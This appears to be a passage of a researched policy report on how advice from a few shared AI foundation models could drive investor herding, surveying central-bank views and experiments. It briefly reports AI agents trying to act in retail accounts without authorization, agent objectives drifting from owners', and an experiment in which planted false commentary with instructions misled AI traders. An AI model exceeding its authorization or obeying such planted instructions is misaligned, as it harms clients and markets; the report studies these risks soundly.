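# Macroprudential Tools for Herding Driven by Concentrated AI Advice

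## Background on herding and macroprudential policy

Macroprudential policy is financial regulation that aims to keep the financial system as a whole stable, rather than to protect any one bank, fund or broker. One danger it addresses is herding, in which many investors make the same trade at the same time because they copy one another or respond alike to a shared signal. When most holders of an asset want to sell at once, the price may have to fall a long way before anyone will buy.

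Artificial intelligence has given investors a new shared signal. Many people now ask chatbots what to do with their savings, and banks, brokers and asset managers use the same technology in their products and their own work. Most of these answers come from a few foundation models, the large AI models on which companies build chatbots and other products. Here, AI advice means a recommendation on saving, investing or trading that a foundation model produces, either directly in a chatbot or through a financial firm's product. Correlated advice is AI advice that moves in the same direction at the same time across many clients. The trades that follow can push down prices, drain investment funds or start a run on a bank.

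### Two kinds of herding

Herding, in the strict sense, means copying other investors. In *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, a survey for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001) say that an investor herds if she would have bought on her own judgement but decides not to when she finds that others have not bought, or if she would not have bought but does so when she finds that others have.

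Copying others can be rational and still lead everyone astray. Suppose investors decide one after another whether to put money into a venture that is as likely to fail as to succeed. Each has a private hint that is right 55% of the time, and each can see what earlier investors did but not what hints they had. Angela goes first and follows her hint. Bob can work out Angela's hint from her action. If his own hint agrees with hers, he does as she did; if not, the two hints cancel and he tosses a coin. If Angela and Bob both invest, Claire should invest too, even if her own hint is unfavorable. Her hint cancels Angela's favorable one, but Bob probably had a favorable hint as well. Everyone after Claire is in the same position, so no investment after Bob's reveals anything new about the venture.

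Economists call this an information cascade. In this example, the chance that one starts within the first four investors is above 93%, and Bikhchandani and Sharma put the chance that it leads investors to the wrong choice at 43.4%. An investor who followed her own hint would be wrong 45% of the time, so the cascade is only slightly more accurate.

In the other kind of herding, investors make the same trades without copying each other. If interest rates suddenly rise, for example, shares become less attractive, and many investors will independently sell some of theirs. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this "spurious" herding and regard it as efficient, since investors in the same situation with the same information ought to act alike.

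AI advice mainly adds to this second kind. Clients ask their questions in private and rarely see what other clients do, so they have little chance to learn from each other's decisions, but they share a source of advice. Imagine 100 investors considering an emerging market, of whom 20 like it and 80 do not. Their disagreement is useful because the 20 are natural buyers for whatever the 80 want to sell. If all 100 ask the same model and get much the same answer, the 20 buyers may disappear, even though no investor has copied another.

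It is doubtful whether herding on shared AI advice can still be called "efficient". When interest rates rise, clients who follow a model's advice are acting on its interpretation of what the rise means for their portfolios, not just on the fact of the rise. A mistake in that interpretation reaches every client at once instead of averaging out across many independent judgements.

Copying can also return through prices. *Artificial Intelligence* (Danielsson, 2026), a chapter of teaching material from the London School of Economics, describes how automated systems could coordinate without communicating. One system withdraws money from a market, prices move, and the others treat the move as information and withdraw too.

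True herding and a common reaction to public news look the same in trading records, so research that only searches for clusters of similar trades cannot separate them, as the New York Fed's *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (2015) points out. Much of the policy debate therefore uses "herding" for both. The ICI's *The IMF on Asset Management*, a sceptical commentary from the US fund industry's association, takes the word to mean simply "correlated trading". The cause still matters a good deal when choosing a remedy. A little new public information can break a cascade, but it does much less when investors rely on a shared model, because they will interpret the new information through that model too.

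### How a foundation model reaches an investor

There are three routes, and they differ in who makes the decision and who places the trade.

| Route | Example | Who decides | Who executes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, used directly | A saver asks whether to sell a bond fund | The client | The client, through a bank or broker |
| An adviser or platform that builds on a model | A wealth app proposes a new mix of shares and bonds | The client, or the firm if the client has delegated the choice | The firm |
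| An institution's own trading or risk desk | A bank's treasury asks how much cash to hold back | Staff, within the institution's limits | The desk |

On the first route, a person has to act on the advice before a trade happens, and people are slow because they forget, argue or put it off. That delay spreads trades out over time, which provides unplanned protection against herding. AI agents, which can act in a user's accounts as well as answer questions, could remove that delay. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that large banks have already found agents trying to act in retail accounts without verifiable authorization, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026).

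The second route ranges from a human adviser who uses a model to draft recommendations to full automation. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, simulates the automated end, where a software agent continuously follows the news, decides what to hold, checks the risk and places the orders for every client. Conventional automated advisers are slower. The one Kohli uses for comparison reviews each client every 21 trading days, on staggered dates.

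For now, institutions are mostly at the cautious end of the third route. Asset managers use AI mainly to support human decisions, according to a policy note by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues. The note draws on a December 2025 report for the scientific advisers of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's macroprudential body. Barr likewise said that generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading. Bank treasuries, which manage banks' cash and funding, may be further along, since Danielsson counts them among the largest users of AI in banks.

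The routes are not independent, since a chatbot, a wealth app and a treasury desk may all use the same model. A November 2026 European Central Bank paper found that shared technology can expose institutions to common risks even when they use it for different tasks (reported in EconoTimes, *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability*, 2026).

### From advice to a fire sale

An example with invented numbers shows how advice could cause instability. In a $200 billion market, one million clients all take advice from the same model. Each has $20,000 invested, so together they hold a tenth of the market. After some bad news, the model's answers turn cautious and each client sells $1,000, for a total of $1 billion. If the price impact (how far a trade of a given size moves the price) is 1% per $1 billion, the market falls by 1%.

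Many portfolios carry a risk overlay, an automatic rule that cuts a client's risky holdings when volatility or losses pass a threshold. One overlay in Kohli's simulation halves a client's exposure once the portfolio is more than 15% below its peak. Suppose that across the market such rules sell $500 million for every 1% fall.

| Round | Sales | Further fall | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clients follow the advice | $1,000 million | 1% | 1% |
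| Overlays respond to the first fall | $500 million | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Overlays respond to the second fall | $250 million | 0.25% | 1.75% |
| All later rounds together | $250 million | 0.25% | 2% |

Half of the final fall comes from selling set off by earlier selling, rather than from the model's assessment of the news. Economists call this a fire sale, meaning forced or hurried selling that lowers prices and causes more selling.

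The general formula is short. If each fall causes a further fall *k* times as large, a first move grows to

first move / (1 − *k*).

Here *k* is 0.5, so the total move is twice the first one. At 0.8 it is five times the first move, and at 1 or above it grows without limit. Kohli shows that *k* depends on the share of the market under AI management, the fraction of that money with an overlay, how hard the overlays sell, and how thin the market is.

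A value of 0.5 makes the arithmetic easy but is probably much too high. In real markets, price impact grows more slowly than the size of the trade (under the usual square-root rule, a sale four times as large moves the price about twice as far), so cascades tend to limit themselves. Even when Kohli removed that limit from a simulation, gave every client an overlay, and gave AI agents control of a fifth of the market, the estimated *k* reached only 0.06. Tail losses in that simulation were still large. Overlays that track the same volatility with the same risk model will sell together whether or not their own sales caused the volatility, and that first simultaneous sale may matter more than the cascade that follows.

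Correlated advice does not always tell institutions to sell. Danielsson describes the choice at the start of any crisis as run or stay. An institution that judges the shock to be mild does best to hold its assets, and perhaps to buy more. If a shared model leads many institutions to that judgement, it steadies the market, but it also makes them run together when they judge the shock to be severe.

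### Where the damage falls

Securities prices are the most obvious place to look for herding, which can affect single securities or the market as a whole. In Kohli's simulation, shared opinions mostly move money from one share to another, so investors crowd into and out of particular securities. Market-wide selling in the simulation comes from the automatic rules.

Many investment funds let investors leave on any day at that day's price, even though the bonds or loans they hold may take much longer to sell. When a fund has to sell assets quickly to repay investors who leave early, those investors get full value and the remaining investors bear much of the cost. A recommendation to switch out of a bond fund, given to a large share of its investors in the same week, could therefore force the manager to sell into a falling market even if the fund's assets are sound.

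Bank deposits have no market price to fall, but a bank cannot repay everyone at once, so a depositor who expects others to withdraw has good reason to go first. Bikhchandani and Sharma distinguish bank runs from their two kinds of herding because each withdrawal directly reduces what is left for other depositors. Barr warned that AI agents might detect signs of strain, or just a better interest rate elsewhere, and move deposits automatically. Withdrawals in search of a better rate may be harder to address, because deposit insurance reassures people who fear losing their money but does not give those seeking a higher return a reason to stay. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositor inertia stand in the way of such automated runs in the near future.

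### Good advice and a fragile system

Herding can arise even when the advice is good. Baldinger (2026), in *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, studied a US wealth platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini, linking clients' questions and the assistant's answers to their later trades. Clients who used the assistant moved 7.6 percentage points of their investment from individual shares toward index funds. The return they gave up through poor diversification fell by 43 basis points (0.43 percentage points) on average, and by 101 among the least diversified. A regulator who considered only the effects on individual clients would have good reason to approve.

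The difficulty is an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it. In the example above, one client's sale of $1,000 lowers the market by a hundred-millionth. This takes about $2,000 off the combined value of everyone's holdings, but the seller's own share of the loss is only about a fiftieth of a cent. No sensible client would take the loss into account, and an adviser with a duty to that client shouldn't either. If a million clients make the same sale, the market loses $2 billion before any overlay acts.

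Buyers benefit when prices fall, so the loss to society comes from the further sales a fall forces, the leveraged firms it pushes into failure and the sound borrowers it cuts off from credit. Firms that expect these effects have a strong reason to sell first. According to Danielsson, when the investment firm Archegos collapsed in 2021, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank sold early and lost little, while Credit Suisse lost $5.5 billion and Nomura $2.87 billion. An AI system instructed to protect one bank would learn from that episode to sell early, and so would its counterpart at every other bank.

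### Supervising firms and supervising the system

Microprudential supervision, the older approach, assesses whether each institution is sound. A supervisor taking this approach would approve of a bank selling risky assets in a downturn, since the sale makes that bank safer. Macroprudential policy considers the effect on the whole system when every bank sells. According to the Toronto Centre's *Integrating Microprudential Supervision with Macroprudential Policy*, externalities make the risk of the system greater than the sum of individual firms' risks. The Bank for International Settlements' *Moving forward with macroprudential frameworks* says it took the 2008 financial crisis to persuade most authorities of this.

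The usual definition comes from the IMF's *Staff Guidance Note on Macroprudential Policy*: the use of primarily prudential tools to limit systemic risk. Systemic risk, in turn, is the risk that damage to all or part of the financial system disrupts financial services badly enough to hurt the wider economy. The standard tools, together with some neighbouring ones from market regulation, are these:

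- Under a countercyclical capital buffer, banks build up extra capital in good years and may draw on it when losses arrive.
- Capital surcharges make the largest and most connected banks fund more of their business with shareholders' money.
- Liquidity requirements oblige banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a spell of withdrawals.
- Caps on mortgages, relative to the value of the home or the borrower's income, restrain household debt.
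- Leverage and margin rules limit how much investors can borrow against their holdings, and so how much they must sell when prices fall.
- Exposure limits restrict how much one institution can have at stake with a single counterparty.
- Redemption tools allow a fund manager to slow withdrawals, or to charge departing investors for the cost of selling assets.
- Circuit breakers pause or limit trading after a large price move or a surge of orders.
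- System-wide stress tests ask many firms how they would react to one shock and then to each other's reactions.
- Critical third-party regimes place an outside supplier, such as a cloud or AI company, under direct financial oversight because many firms depend on it.

Most of the older tools work on balance sheets, so they are poorly suited to AI advice. The company behind a chatbot does not own the shares that its users sell, and extra capital helps a bank survive a fire sale but does not make the advice people receive more varied. Cecchetti and colleagues think that recalibrating existing tools, starting with capital and liquidity requirements, is likely to be enough to keep the system resilient. But they add that the concentration of AI providers and the uniformity of their models may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential framework.

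## What central banks, the IMF and the FSB have concluded

Official bodies give similar accounts of how AI could cause herding, but they have found little sign of it so far. They mostly propose monitoring and research, and they disagree about how well existing safeguards would work.

The main bodies are the IMF, the European Central Bank (ECB), the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation for the G20 countries. *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2026) sets out the most detailed framework. Two of its four authors work for the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), but they write in their own names.

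### Three different risks

Official publications on AI and financial stability usually discuss several risks together. Three of these are easy to confuse because they involve the same few AI companies.

| Risk | What happens | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Similar decisions | The models work normally but lead many investors to make the same trade | More varied advice, or slower trading |
| Failure of a shared supplier | A model or cloud service stops working, and many firms lose it together | Backups and a second supplier |
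| Fall in AI share prices | Investors lose confidence in AI companies' future profits and sell their shares and debt | Less borrowing by investors, more capital at banks |

Only similar decisions count as herding by advice.

In June 2026, Europe lost access to two advanced AI models from a shared supplier, which abruptly suspended both after a US export-control directive covered them. One became available again weeks later, while the other remained limited to organisations vetted by the US administration. ECB President Christine Lagarde described the episode in a speech, *Where AI risks meet* (ECB, 2026), which The Brussels Times summarised in *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026). A bank that relied on either model faced the same problem regardless of what advice the model had given.

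Officials at the ECB and on the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee have paid a good deal of attention to share prices in 2026, according to Central Banking's news report *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026). The ECB's November *Financial Stability Review* (2026) describes current valuations as dependent on very ambitious expectations for AI companies' earnings. The IMF's Tobias Adrian was calmer in his June speech, *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026). He argued that the market did not yet look like a classic bubble, because earnings had kept beating forecasts and investors were still telling strong companies from weak ones.

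The FSB's letter to the G20 in August 2026 is mostly about these other risks. In *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*, Andrew Bailey (2026), who chairs the FSB and is also governor of the Bank of England, warned of a disorderly market correction and of dangers from the most advanced AI models. Randall (2026), in *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets*, reported on the letter and on warnings from US and Canadian regulators, and listed the concerns as stretched valuations, rising borrowing by retail investors and weak cyber defences. Borrowing would make a herd's selling worse, but none of these concerns is about investors receiving the same advice.

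Someone who confuses the risk of outages with the risk of herding may choose the wrong tool. A bank worried about outages can contract with a second AI company as a backup. This does not reduce herding, because the bank still gets its everyday advice from the first company, and the second company's model might give the same answer. The UK's regime for critical third parties has a similar limit. The Treasury can designate an AI provider if a failure or disruption of its services would threaten financial stability. A provider whose model runs reliably but steers a million clients in the same direction does not obviously meet that test.

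The risks can still trigger each other. For instance, many models might respond in the same way to a sharp fall in AI shares.

### How herding would arise

The usual explanation for AI-driven herding is that models built on the same foundations and data will respond to events in the same way. In its November 2024 report on AI, the FSB listed "market correlations" as one of four main vulnerabilities, alongside dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. In a July 2026 article, *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change*, Adrian expected future flash crashes (very fast collapses in price) to come less from coding errors than from many AI systems reacting at once to the same information. If that is right, testing each system for errors would not prevent such a crash.

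Cecchetti and colleagues go further by matching the features of AI against five long-known sources of systemic risk:

- **Liquidity mismatch:** institutions hold assets that are slow to sell, but have promised investors or depositors their money back at short notice.
- **Common exposures:** many institutions stand to lose from the same event.
- **Interconnectedness:** institutions have complex claims on each other.
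- **Lack of substitutes:** few suppliers offer a service that the system cannot do without.
- **Leverage:** institutions rely heavily on borrowed money.

They identify five features of AI that could make these problems worse: provider concentration and barriers to entry, model uniformity, difficulty of monitoring, users' excessive trust, and speed. Uniformity, trust and speed matter most for herding. Similar models recommend similar positions to investors, trusting users adopt those positions without consulting other sources, and speed leaves less time for anyone to object or for buyers to appear.

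Their note describes at least three ways a herd could form. The simplest is a shared reaction to news, as in Adrian's article.

Another is a shared underestimate of extreme losses. Models learn mostly from the past, and extreme losses are rare, so a model may underestimate their likelihood, and firms that use similar models will make the same mistake together. Suppose ten banks all rely on a model that puts the chance of a collapse in some type of bond at one in a thousand. Then a single borrower defaults in an unexpected way, and the model raises its estimate to one in fifty. All ten banks now hold more risk than they meant to, and all want to sell. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that information about an extreme event can set off the rush to sell, even if the event never happens.

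A herd could also form when people stop trusting a model. People tend to abandon an algorithm quickly once they have seen it make a mistake. If a widely used model turned out to have a serious flaw, investors who had taken positions on its advice might all reverse them in the same week. A supervisor that found and announced such a flaw could therefore start the run it was trying to prevent.

The Bank of England is most concerned with AI agents. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, warned in a June speech, *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), that agents responding similarly to the same triggers could amplify volatility, especially if their objectives drifted from those their owners had set. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which sets UK macroprudential policy, sees an externality in the decision to adopt agents, because a firm may adopt them sooner, or with fewer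 precautions, than would be best for the financial system.

Adrian also thinks well-governed AI could offset human biases and make decisions more diverse. In an ECB experiment reported in *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence*, Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) found that large language models were less prone to bank-run dynamics than a simpler kind of learning algorithm, though the language models' behaviour was varied and hard to predict.

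Most of these accounts concern financial firms and their trading systems. Advice to ordinary savers gets much less attention. Cecchetti and colleagues come closest to addressing it when they describe AI suggesting similar strategies to a wide range of investors, a scenario they introduce with the words "We can imagine".

### How strong the evidence is

The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) contains the clearest official verdict. In April 2025 the committee had set out four channels of risk: the use of AI in banks' and insurers' decisions, its use in financial markets, failures at AI suppliers, and cyberattacks. In March 2026 it reviewed the latest evidence on each and found "little evidence" that the financial system had adopted advanced AI in a way that would create systemic risk, or that firms were using it for core decisions in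 lending, insurance, trading or investment. The main reason was that firms judged advanced AI too hard to interpret and predict for the gains to be worth the risk.

Other authorities report much the same. Lagarde cited a 2026 survey in which 5% of asset managers let AI make investment recommendations or trades autonomously or semi-autonomously. Breeden reported in June that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. Federal Reserve Governor Michael Barr said in November that autonomous trading by generative AI was not yet widespread.

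Nearly nine in ten of the euro area's significant banks already use generative AI, according to The Brussels Times, even though its autonomy is limited. Advice from a shared model can lead investors to make similar trades even when a person approves each one, if that person usually agrees with the model. The degree of autonomy is therefore a better indicator of how fast a herd could move than of whether one exists.

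Some of the IMF's evidence is also about trading speed. Its October 2024 *Global Financial Stability Report* found that AI-driven exchange-traded funds replaced their holdings about once a month, while a typical actively managed share fund took more than a year. Fast trading could make a sell-off worse, but it does not establish that the funds buy and sell the same assets, since two funds that replace all their holdings each month may have none in common.

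The ECB's main analysis of AI in finance is Weistroffer's *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (2026), a special feature published on 18 November. It draws on surveys and on evidence from banks and investment funds. According to EconoTimes, the feature cautions that results from different surveys are not directly comparable, because they defined AI differently, asked different questions and covered different groups. It also cites figures from the AI company Anthropic on how people use its chatbot. Automation, in which the system carries out a task rather than helping the user with it, rose from 27% of task-oriented conversations in January 2025 to 39% in August. The conversations covered all kinds of work, so the figures are only a rough guide to finance.

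These surveys also miss people who consult chatbots about their own investments. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's markets regulator, survey the firms they regulate, and the figure Lagarde cited comes from asset managers. A saver who asks a chatbot whether to sell a bond fund, and then sells it through an ordinary brokerage account, would not be counted as an AI user in either, because the broker would record a normal order. Cecchetti and colleagues cite reports that ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, but that figure does not measure how many ask about their investments and act on the answers. The finding that AI use is not yet systemic is therefore fairly well supported for institutions but almost untested for the public.

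It could also go out of date quickly. The Financial Policy Committee expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", because firms intended to use more advanced AI and might reassess its costs and benefits as the technology improved. If caution has kept firms from herding, more reliable models could remove that protection. They might make individual firms safer while making the system more uniform.

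The official bodies are fairly open about how much of this is conjecture. Cecchetti and colleagues call their policy proposals an extrapolation from developments at the time of writing, and distinguish features AI already has from those it might acquire, such as an ability to escape human control. Adrian includes the spread of fast AI trading into less liquid markets in a "downside scenario". The Bank of England is studying the conditions under which AI agents could herd, which implies that it does not yet know whether they would. The causal steps are plausible, and some resemble past crises, but these documents contain no estimate of how likely AI-driven herding is or how much damage it would do.

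### What they propose

| Body | Similar decisions | Shared suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| FSB | Indicators for monitoring AI use; good practice for individual firms | Firms should manage their own reliance on outside suppliers |
| IMF | Map which strategies move together; include AI in stress tests; more openness about which models firms use | Map dependencies; minimum standards for key providers; plans for simultaneous outages |
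| ECB | Better data on AI use; changes to market safeguards | Stronger oversight of critical providers |
| Bank of England | Scenario analysis and simulations of herding; possibly a market-wide brake on AI trading | Designation of critical third parties |

The FSB's most recent policy work on AI does the least to address herding. In June 2026 the FSB consulted on 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI, and in October it published the final version, which also has 12 (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*). According to the law firm Orrick's summary of the June draft, *Financial Stability Board publishes report on 'sound' AI practices for financial institutions* (2026), four of the practices cover firm-wide governance, including the board's role. Six cover the life of an AI system, from risk assessment and model choice to human oversight, and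 the other two cover cyber risk and outside suppliers.

All 12 FSB practices are addressed to individual firms. The one on suppliers does mention concentration, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*, but a firm can only manage its own dependence on a supplier. Twenty banks could each follow the practices carefully by comparing the available models, choosing the most accurate and best documented, testing it and having staff review its output. If all 20 chose the same model, every bank would have done what the FSB recommends, but the system would have one adviser where it might have had several, and no single bank could see this. The FSB said in the consultation that it did not intend the practices to become an international standard, so they are unlikely to change much on their own.

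The FSB's earlier report on monitoring AI adoption, published in October 2025, is more useful here. It includes indicators that authorities could use to track reliance on particular suppliers.

Adrian's proposals for the IMF do cover the system as a whole. He wants authorities to identify which strategies are likely to move together, and to run stress tests that capture the speed, scale and interaction of AI-based decisions. Both depend on better data about which firms use which models, so he also asks for more transparency. In its October 2024 report, the IMF had gone a little further toward binding rules, suggesting that authorities and exchanges consider new ways of halting trading in an AI-driven crash and review margin requirements.

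Cecchetti and colleagues offer the longest list of specific changes, although several would do little about herding itself:

- **Capital.** They would reconsider how much capital banks hold against operational risk, since AI may make cyberattacks more frequent and more sophisticated. This protects a bank from a different danger.
- **Liquidity.** Current requirements are based on the withdrawals expected in a 30-day period of stress, and those expectations may be too low if AI makes deposit runs faster. A larger reserve would not prevent a run, but the bank would survive longer without having to sell other assets cheaply.
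- **Circuit breakers.** Authorities may need to apply them to more markets and allow them to act more often, perhaps with AI deciding when.
- **Central bank lending.** Central banks may need to lend to a wider range of institutions, and much faster. They might even use AI to run their lending over intervals too short for people to react. An institution that can borrow against its assets has less need to dump them.
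- **Labels.** Funds whose strategies are set by AI would have to tell investors so. A label reading "uses AI" would be of little use against herding. One that named the model would at least allow an authority to add up how much money follows it.
- **A stake for AI providers.** Providers would share in the losses when their products cause harm, much as investors expect hedge fund managers to put their own money into their funds.

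The last idea is the most novel, but it could fail to discourage herding. A provider that had to compensate each client for bad advice would try to make each piece of advice prudent. In a falling market, the prudent advice for each client may be to sell, and the provider would then tell everyone to sell. To avoid this, the charge would have to depend on the combined effect of the advice on the market, which is much harder to measure than one client's loss. Cecchetti and colleagues note that the law would first have to clarify who is responsible when AI contributes to a harmful outcome.

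### The charge of "wait and see"

The sharpest public dispute over official policy has been in the UK, where the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the Bank of England of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. The committee wanted the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests, and the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026.

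Breeden (2026) rejected the charge in a letter dated 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She described a regular survey of firms, meetings with banks and insurers, and a consortium of officials and industry experts that is studying concentration and contagion. She agreed in principle on stress tests, but promised only that AI scenarios would feed into the Bank's wider programme. No provider had yet been designated, though Treasury officials were gathering evidence.

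In the part of its reply most relevant to herding, the Bank describes its work on simulations in which AI agents trade in an artificial market. It is working with the Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) and Germany's central bank to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Breeden has said the work could also test remedies, such as building public policy goals into the agents' objectives or adding a switch that would limit or halt trading across the market.

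The Bank is studying herding but reported no other work on it. A premature rule could discourage useful advice or favour the AI companies that lead today. But neither Breeden nor the Financial Policy Committee named a level of AI use, or of similarity between models, at which the Bank would act. Without such a threshold, Parliament will find it difficult to tell careful preparation from delay.

### Where the bodies disagree

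Cecchetti and colleagues would extend circuit breakers as AI spreads, but Adrian doubts that they will work where they may be needed most. In his June speech, he said generative AI lets firms write, test and launch trading strategies faster, which could bring high-speed trading to assets that people now trade slowly, such as corporate bonds. Many of these assets are traded privately between dealers and clients, not on an exchange. An exchange can stop all trading in a share because every order passes through its systems, but there may be nobody who can stop all the private deals.

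The FSB includes human oversight among its 12 practices, and many firms cite it as a safeguard. Breeden argued in June that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does "is unlikely to be realistic", and that regulators did not design current rules with autonomous agents in mind. Her emphasis had changed noticeably since her April letter, which defended the Bank's practice of applying the same rules to every technology but promised to keep that practice under review. If she is right, regulators cannot count on keeping the protection that slow human decisions now provide.

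The hardest question is how to treat the leading AI companies. The ECB wants stronger oversight of critical providers, and the Bank of England supports a regime that would bring some of them under direct supervision. Adrian also recommends minimum standards, but in his July article he warned authorities against policies that implicitly favour a small set of approved providers or push firms toward the same choices. Banks that must justify their choice of supplier to a supervisor will prefer one the authorities already know, so a policy meant to make suppliers safer will also make the advice banks receive more alike.

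Minimum standards can have a similar effect by raising costs. A large company can spread the cost of audits and backup systems over many customers, but a new entrant may be unable to afford them. Cecchetti and colleagues already regard the cost of developing a new model as a serious barrier, which is one reason they want competition policy used alongside financial regulation. Authorities may have to accept some trade-off, because a market with a few closely supervised providers should have fewer outages than one with many, but is less likely to produce varied advice.

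Supervisors could add to the uniformity themselves. Central banks increasingly use AI to look for signs of trouble, and Cecchetti and colleagues expect them to rely on a very small number of tools. Cecchetti and colleagues would like supervisors to build their own systems where possible, and to pool resources across EU countries to pay for them. Adrian puts more weight on keeping human judgement in charge. A supervisor that monitors the market with the same model investors use may share their blind spots, and would then be slow to notice that they were all making the same mistake.

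## Does AI advice make investors act alike? The evidence

In experiments, AI models that see the same information tend to trade alike, although they rarely copy one another. There is much less evidence from real markets. People clearly use chatbots when they trade, but researchers know little about whether the chatbots lead them to make similar trades.

In most of the experiments, researchers describe a market to a language model, ask it to buy, sell or hold, and repeat this many times. The money is imaginary, and the researchers set the asset's true value themselves, so they can tell a good trade from a bad one, which nobody can do reliably in a real market.

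### How closely the models agree

The most direct measurement comes from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026), which gave seven models the same 64 market scenarios. The scenarios varied in the gap between price and true value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views.

They then split each trade into two parts. The first is the response to mispricing, as when a sensible trader buys a share worth $120 for $100. Agreement on this part helps because it moves the price toward the true value. The second is everything else, such as following trends or reacting to what analysts think. This part cancels out in a large crowd if it varies independently from trader to trader, but if it is correlated, some of it remains however large the crowd becomes.

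The reason is a short piece of algebra. Suppose there are *N* traders, the leftover part of each one's trades has variance σ², and the average correlation between two traders is ρ. The variance of the crowd's average trade is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by *N*². There are *N* variances, each equal to σ², and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ² on average. Dividing and rearranging gives

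variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² / *N* + ρσ².

The first term shrinks toward zero as the crowd grows. The second term, ρσ², does not depend on *N*, so it sets a floor.

Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. Putting those figures into the formula gives the following:

| Number of traders | Variance with the measured correlation | Variance if traders were independent |
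|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 2 | 0.0155 | 0.0105 |
| 8 | 0.0114 | 0.0026 |
| 1,000 | 0.0100 | 0.00002 |

A crowd of any size therefore varies about as much as two independent traders would. The typical size of a swing is the square root of the variance, so the crowd still moves about 70% as far as a single model.

This floor measures agreement rather than error. Ross and colleagues removed only the response to mispricing, so the remainder includes any shared reaction to trends or analysts' views, and some of those reactions may be sensible. They also averaged five answers from each model in each scenario. A real client gets one answer, which has more random variation than an average, so advice to individual clients is probably less correlated than these figures suggest.

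The more capable two models were, the more closely their leftover trades matched. Ross and colleagues tested this across all 21 pairs of models, measuring general capability with a test of knowledge and reasoning and with ratings from people who compare chatbots' answers. Both measures strongly predicted how closely the trades matched. But each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent, and the result is less certain than its p-values (0.001 or lower) suggest. Most of the models were also small or cheap, and newer models have since overtaken even the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4.6.

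The floor depends on the variance as well as the correlation, so a higher correlation does not always raise it. A more capable model may just be less erratic, which would lower the variance and also raise the correlation, since random noise hides what two models have in common. Ross and colleagues recognise that the floor rises only if the increase in correlation outweighs the fall in variance, but they test only how capability relates to the correlation.

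Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Ross and colleagues conclude that using models from more providers does not address the main cause of correlated behaviour. This would matter to anyone hoping to reduce herding by limiting concentration, but the test behind it is weak. Their appendix lists eight models, two from each of four companies, so a set of seven can include only three pairs from the same company. With so few pairs, the test could miss even a fairly large effect.

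### When agreement helps and when it hurts

Ross and colleagues also simulated markets in a single share, each lasting 100 rounds. The share's true value rose from $100 to $120 after a third of the rounds and fell to $90 after two thirds. Each market contained copies of one AI model, mixed in different proportions with "noise traders" who bought and sold at random.

With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the true value as the AI's share of trading grew. The models' agreement helped here because they all traded against the same mispricing. They differed mainly in how large an order they placed for a given mispricing. When AI did all the trading, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite placed the largest orders and left an average pricing error of about $1.33. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model, placed smaller orders and left an error of $2.10.

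The researchers then gave every AI trader eight pieces of commentary in every round, each with the false claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and an instruction to use a lower figure. A trader that saw a fair value of $120 and believed the commentary would value the share at about $90, and would sell at $100 when it should have bought.

When AI did all the trading, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as in a market of noise traders alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traded in the right direction 42% of the time, worse than chance. When the commentary was mixed and harmless, all three models traded in the right direction every time.

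The experiment shows that shared false information can turn the models' agreement from a benefit into a danger, but it is a poor guide to how likely that is. The commentary was unanimous, continued without a break, and included instructions to act on it, so the experiment tested how readily the models follow instructions as well as their judgement. It also didn't compare the models with people. Noise traders ignore all information, so they can't be misled, but people who read the same eight comments might have made the same mistake as the models.

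### Models rarely copy one another

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Hansen and Lee, two economists in the Federal Reserve system, studied whether AI models herd in the strict sense of copying other investors. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, but replaced the professionals with four AI models.

In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100. Traders act in turn, and each sees the current price, all earlier trades, and a private hint that is right 70% of the time. In one version, the price adjusts fully after each trade, so ignoring the hint is never worthwhile. In another, the dealer who sets the price doubts that there is any news and adjusts it slowly, so following the crowd is sometimes the best choice.

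| | Professionals | AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Price adjusts fully: followed their own hint | 46% | 61% |
| Price adjusts fully: made the same trade whatever the hint | 19% | 9% |
| Price adjusts slowly: followed their own hint | 51% | 97% |
| Price adjusts slowly: made the same trade whatever the hint | 12% | 0% |

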